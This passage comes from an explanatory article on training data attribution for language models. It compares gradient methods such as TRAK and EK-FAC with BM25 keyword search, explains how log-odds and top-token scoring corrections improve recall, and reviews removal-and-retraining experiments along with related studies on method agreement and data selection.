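| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
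| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TRAK and EK-FAC found most of the documents when each function had only one, but did worse as the number of documents per function grew. Every gradient method scored near zero when Yu and colleagues added the lookalikes, which they call distractors, one for every document. Each distractor is a single line about a different function, such as "The output of g7(41) is v7".

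BM25's success is not very impressive, because the name f7 appears in the query and in every document about f7, but nowhere else, so a keyword search can easily find those documents. In the second task, the words for an item's properties make the search easy in the same way. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for datasets in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut. Still, the gradient methods failed to find a connection that was plain in the text.

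TRAK collapsed partly because the version in the table compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 as the number of documents rose from 1 to 50. TrackStar ran without two of its corrections. One of them reduces the weight of wording that all the queries share, which might have helped against distractors that copy the query's wording.

The fall in recall could also be partly due to fewer repetitions of the data. Every model trained for about the same number of steps, so it went through the data 200 times when each function had one document and only four times when each had 50. The number of functions usually mattered less than the number of documents, although EK-FAC's recall with ten documents per function fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions doubled to 100.

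### Are the distractors really irrelevant?

Some distractors may be true proponents, although Yu and colleagues count every distractor in the top places as a mistake because it isn't about f7. The distractor for f7 has the same wording as the query and ends in the same answer, v7, so training on it could well make v7 more likely after "The output of f7(67) is", just as a sentence about Pigalle's birth in Paris can make "Paris" more likely for David.

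The models didn't need the distractors to learn the functions. When trained on the same documents without distractors, they answered every query correctly once each function had five documents, whereas accuracy with distractors was between 78% and 99%. But the distractors may still have affected the answers of the models that trained on them. To find out, the researchers could remove only the lines about g7, retrain the model and check whether v7 becomes less likely for f7.

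The results without distractors do not have this problem. In those tests, every document is about one of the functions, and only the documents about f7 link it to v7, so low recall is much stronger evidence that the ranking failed.

### Why the evidence gets lost

A document's gradient is made up of contributions from each of its tokens, so its influence score can also be split by token. Grosse and colleagues used such token scores to show which parts of a passage mattered. They caution that a token's score doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because the model's calculation at each token also depends on the earlier ones.

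A typical document about f7 has roughly 240 tokens, and only a few of them give the function's value. The others are headings, explanations, code and punctuation. Each contributes a little to the score by chance, and together they can outweigh the few that give the value, which Yu and colleagues call dilution.

The usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, makes dilution worse. The alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)). When p changes, the first has a slope of −1/p and the second a slope of −1/(p(1 − p)). The first slope is (1 − p) times the second, and since the parameters affect both losses only through p,

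gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Here is an invented example with two tokens from a document about f7:

| Token | Probability p | Score with log-odds | Score with the usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value v7 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| An unrelated word | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The value counts 20 times as much as the unrelated word with log-odds, but less than a third as much with the usual loss. The tokens that state the fact are often the ones the model has learned best, so the usual loss reduces their influence the most. This is saturation again, but within a single document, and unit normalisation can't correct it because it scales all of a document's tokens by the same amount.

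In one case, the usual loss ranked a document 1,499th out of 1,500 even though it stated the correct sorting rule, and the document's highest-scoring tokens were item names. Using log-odds instead moved the document up to 12th, and its highest-scoring tokens became the words for the correct queue.

TRAK already uses log-odds, but it also applies a factor of 1 − p to the whole document, which largely undoes the benefit. In the data with distractors, the models had memorised the documents about the functions, and this factor was below 0.01 for those documents but between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. Even with log-odds, applying this factor ranked a distractor first for every query.

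### Two corrections

Yu and colleagues made two changes that work with most gradient methods. They used the gradient of the negative log-odds at every token, and they scored a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test, the plain gradient dot product had to rank 50 documents for each of 50 functions, plus the same number of distractors. Its recall was:

- 0.01 with the usual loss and all tokens
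- 0.30 with the usual loss and the top ten tokens
- 0.35 with log-odds and all tokens
- 1.00 with both changes.

Across the datasets, the two changes together raised the average recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. Without distractors, nearly all of the improvement came from log-odds, which alone raised the dot product's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99. Using the top ten tokens without log-odds raised it only to 0.12.

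With distractors, length also mattered. A distractor has about 12 tokens, so averaging over all tokens divides its score by 12 instead of 240. Adding up the log-odds scores of all the tokens instead raised the dot product's average recall from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC's from 0.18 to 0.99. Much of the apparent confusion about similar wording therefore comes from averaging, which favors short texts.

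The corrections worked less well on the sorting rules. EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55 and the dot product from 0.04 to 0.31, but both remained far below BM25's perfect score. TrackStar reached only 0.13 on the data with distractors. Yu and colleagues suspect that its unit normalisation favours short texts, but they haven't checked this.

Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens also discards the tokens with negative scores, a drawback that recall doesn't measure. A document that mostly makes the answer less likely can still get a high score because of ten favourable tokens. The corrected ranking may find proponents well, but it no longer identifies opponents by placing them last.

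Log-odds also changes what the score measures. The model was trained with the usual loss, so one more step on a document would hardly change the probabilities of tokens it already predicts well, and the usual gradient reflects this. Log-odds gives those tokens the weight they might have had when the model was still learning them. That makes it less suitable for predicting the effect of the next training step but perhaps better for finding where the model learned something. The best evidence on this comes from removing texts and retraining.

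### Repeating the removal test

Yu and colleagues repeated the 2023 removal experiment on real facts, again with mT5-small. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning, removed 11,522 training examples (0.7% of the data) and fine-tuned the original model again. Without any removal, retrained models answered 86% of the 50 queries correctly on average. The table shows the drop in accuracy from that level in percentage points, usually averaged over eight retrained models. "Corrected" methods use log-odds and, for EK-FAC and the dot product, only the top ten tokens. TRAK can't be restricted to the top ten tokens because its way of compressing gradients gives no scores for single tokens.

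| Examples removed | Fall, original score | Fall, corrected score | Share of labelled proponents removed (corrected score where available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 8 | 40 | 24% |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 30 | 46 | 28% |
| Top-ranked by gradient dot product | 7 | 23 | 18% |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 15 | – | 76% |
| All labelled proponents | 9 | – | 100% |

Log-odds improved all three gradient methods, but keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference here. This result supports log-odds much more strongly than the results on invented functions do, because it shows, without depending on anybody's labels, that the corrected scores identify examples the models needed.

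The results also confirm the most surprising finding of 2023. Removing every labelled proponent had little effect, and the removal with the largest effect left nearly three quarters of them in the training data. The figures for BM25 and the labelled proponents come from only three retrained models each, but the differences are too large to be explained by the small number of models.

To check whether the removed examples mattered only for these facts, Yu and colleagues also tested 5,797 other facts with the same relations, such as other people's native languages. Removing the examples chosen using corrected TRAK scores lowered accuracy on these other facts by 12 points, and removing those chosen using EK-FAC lowered it by 14. The drop was 2 points for BM25 and 1 for the labelled proponents. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points. So part of the effect comes from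 examples that teach a general pattern. But accuracy fell about three times as much on the 50 chosen facts, so most of the effect is specific to those facts, even though most of their labelled proponents were still in the data.

Even after the best removal, the models still answered about 20 of the 50 queries correctly. As in 2023, either there were too many important examples to remove within this limit, or the methods missed many of them.

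### Why TRAK's original score did so much worse than in 2023

Park and colleagues reported a fall of 34% for TRAK, compared with 8 points in the new experiment. Their figure includes chance errors from retraining, but these probably accounted for no more than about 10 points, because their removal of examples based on BM25 lowered accuracy by only 10% in total. That leaves a real effect of at least about 24 points for TRAK, three times the new figure.

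They also removed more examples, 17,914 instead of 11,522. But in the new experiment, the fall was 9 points after removing 2,000 examples, 10 after 5,000 and 8 after 11,522, so removing more would probably not have increased it. The factor 1 − p can't explain the difference by itself, because both experiments used it.

The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used different numbers of models. Park and colleagues averaged TRAK over ten models to reduce the effect of chance, and Yu and colleagues used one. The experiments also used different facts, and the new one left out the formatting tokens around each answer. Running the new test with ten models would show how much the averaging matters. If averaging accounts for most of the gap, the 8 points mainly show that TRAK needs several models. That would be a practical problem for large language models, which few people can afford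 to train ten times.

### Swapped facts

*DATE-LM*, which found BM25 far ahead on real facts, includes a second task meant to make keyword search less useful. The researchers picked 20 pairs of names, such as Italy and Canada or Microsoft and Google. For each pair, they took the training examples whose answer was the first name and replaced it with the second in half of them. One altered example said that Caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. Models fine-tuned on this data made similar mistakes on new questions, such as answering "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. The task is to find the altered examples that led to such an answer.

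On this task, the best gradient methods did better than BM25. With Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested, the MRR was 0.97 for the cosine of gradients and 0.83 for BM25. The plain dot product of gradients scored only 0.30, another sign of how much normalisation matters. But comparing the model's internal representations of texts also scored 0.97, without needing gradients.

No training example states that Ferrero died in Canada. The correct results are apparently the other examples with the same swap, so the task tests whether a method can find the source of a pattern. The result is therefore consistent with BM25's success on CATT and the earlier datasets, where the correct texts state the fact itself. The ranking of methods depends largely on which texts the experimenter counts as correct.

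Results from retraining are more consistent. For the two smaller models, removing the ten examples with the highest gradient cosines reduced the swapped answers more than removing BM25's top ten. *DATE-LM* also ran a removal test with the real facts, using LESS, a gradient method that rescales gradients as the optimiser does. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LESS was almost useless at finding the labelled texts, with an MRR of 0.01 compared with 0.85 for BM25. But removing LESS's top ten left the model answering 29% of the queries correctly, compared with 39% after removing BM25's. In this test too, removing the texts that best state a fact did not do the most damage.

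### Do influence functions work at all?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly on most of them, while using a lot of computation and memory. Its most basic objection is that influence functions are defined by changes in a model's parameters, which may not reflect changes in its behaviour. A model's billions of parameters can change in many ways without changing its answers.

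The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that this conclusion is too broad. EK-FAC is an influence function, and removing the examples it ranked highest changed the model's behaviour, lowering accuracy by 30 points even without the corrections. On the invented functions, changing the loss turned very poor rankings into nearly perfect ones, so poor results can come from a choice that is easy to change. But the objection is still partly right, because the scores depend on small-step approximations, and nobody has shown that these hold when large groups of texts are removed from a large model's pretraining data.

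Comparing internal representations also gives very uneven results. This method tied for second place on the swapped facts with the largest model, but its average recall on the invented functions was only 0.10. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

An attribution method can also be trained on the results of retraining. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model 10,000 times on different sets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on other examples. They then trained a text embedding model, AirRep, to predict which sets would give lower loss. On four collections of instructions and answers, AirRep's predictions had an average correlation of 0.26 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method and 0.10 for a keyword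 method.

AirRep calculates no gradients when it ranks texts, so a method can predict influence without them, but it needs evidence about how models respond to training. Ordinary text search lacks this evidence. Before AirRep's embedding model was trained on it, the model's correlation was only 0.08. The test used general instructions, so it doesn't show how well AirRep would trace facts.

### Different methods, different rankings

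The choice of method would matter less if several methods gave similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text embedding models or shared words. For each task and model, the paper compared the methods' rankings of 1,000 training documents.

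Methods of different kinds agreed very little. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible, and the pattern was similar across models. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one kind of method is not a reliable substitute for another. Anyone who uses a keyword search to draw up a short list and then ranks the list by gradients may therefore miss the texts with the highest gradient scores.

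They also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Gradient methods with and without the Hessian did well on this test, although the correlation between their full rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that two methods can agree about pairs of documents without agreeing about the whole ranking.

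This interpretation has a problem. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If two methods agree on 80% of pairs, tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is a strong correlation. If they agree on only 20%, tau is −0.6. But the second test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule can reverse the order, so it would be about 80% accurate in both cases. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the two rankings are similar for some queries and roughly reversed for others. The methods would then largely agree on which documents are at the two ends, but not on which end holds the proponents.

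Disagreement between methods does not show which one is right, and Schoenegger and Roth deliberately did not test that. They suggest combining different kinds of methods because each may capture a different part of the influence. But some may be wrong, and only experiments such as retraining can show whether they are.

### Explaining a model and choosing its next texts

Developers often want to use these rankings to choose training data, but the results so far are modest. *DATE-LM* also tested this by continuing the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on data selected by different methods. At the later of two stages, the model's average score on seven benchmarks was 49.8% with random data, 50.3% with gradient similarity and 50.6% with a simple classifier that identifies educational text. Compared with random selection, gradient similarity took about 11 times as much computation, and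 the classifier took only 7% more.

This doesn't show that the gradient rankings explain the model badly. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper from November 2026, treats a text's past contribution and its future usefulness as separate questions that need separate evidence. A text that was useless early on may become useful once the model has learned something else.

The paper proposes using the rankings to find which properties of text help, then testing those properties on new data. As an example, it cites a study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the text that made a small model produce toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. They then looked at single tokens and found that common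 function words and isolated unusual tokens had inflated the scores of many documents. After correcting for this, they penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, which cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level with little harm to the model's fluency.

This result supports Yu and colleagues' diagnosis in a very different setting, since the useful information was again in a few tokens and hidden by the scores of whole documents. It also supports the position paper's view that an explanation can be more useful than the ranking it came from. However, the researchers tested the selected tokens only on the same collection of text, so the property they found may not carry over to other data. The position paper accepts that its position would fail if such rules did no better on new data than selection methods that use fewer resources, once the resources used to discover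 the rules are counted.
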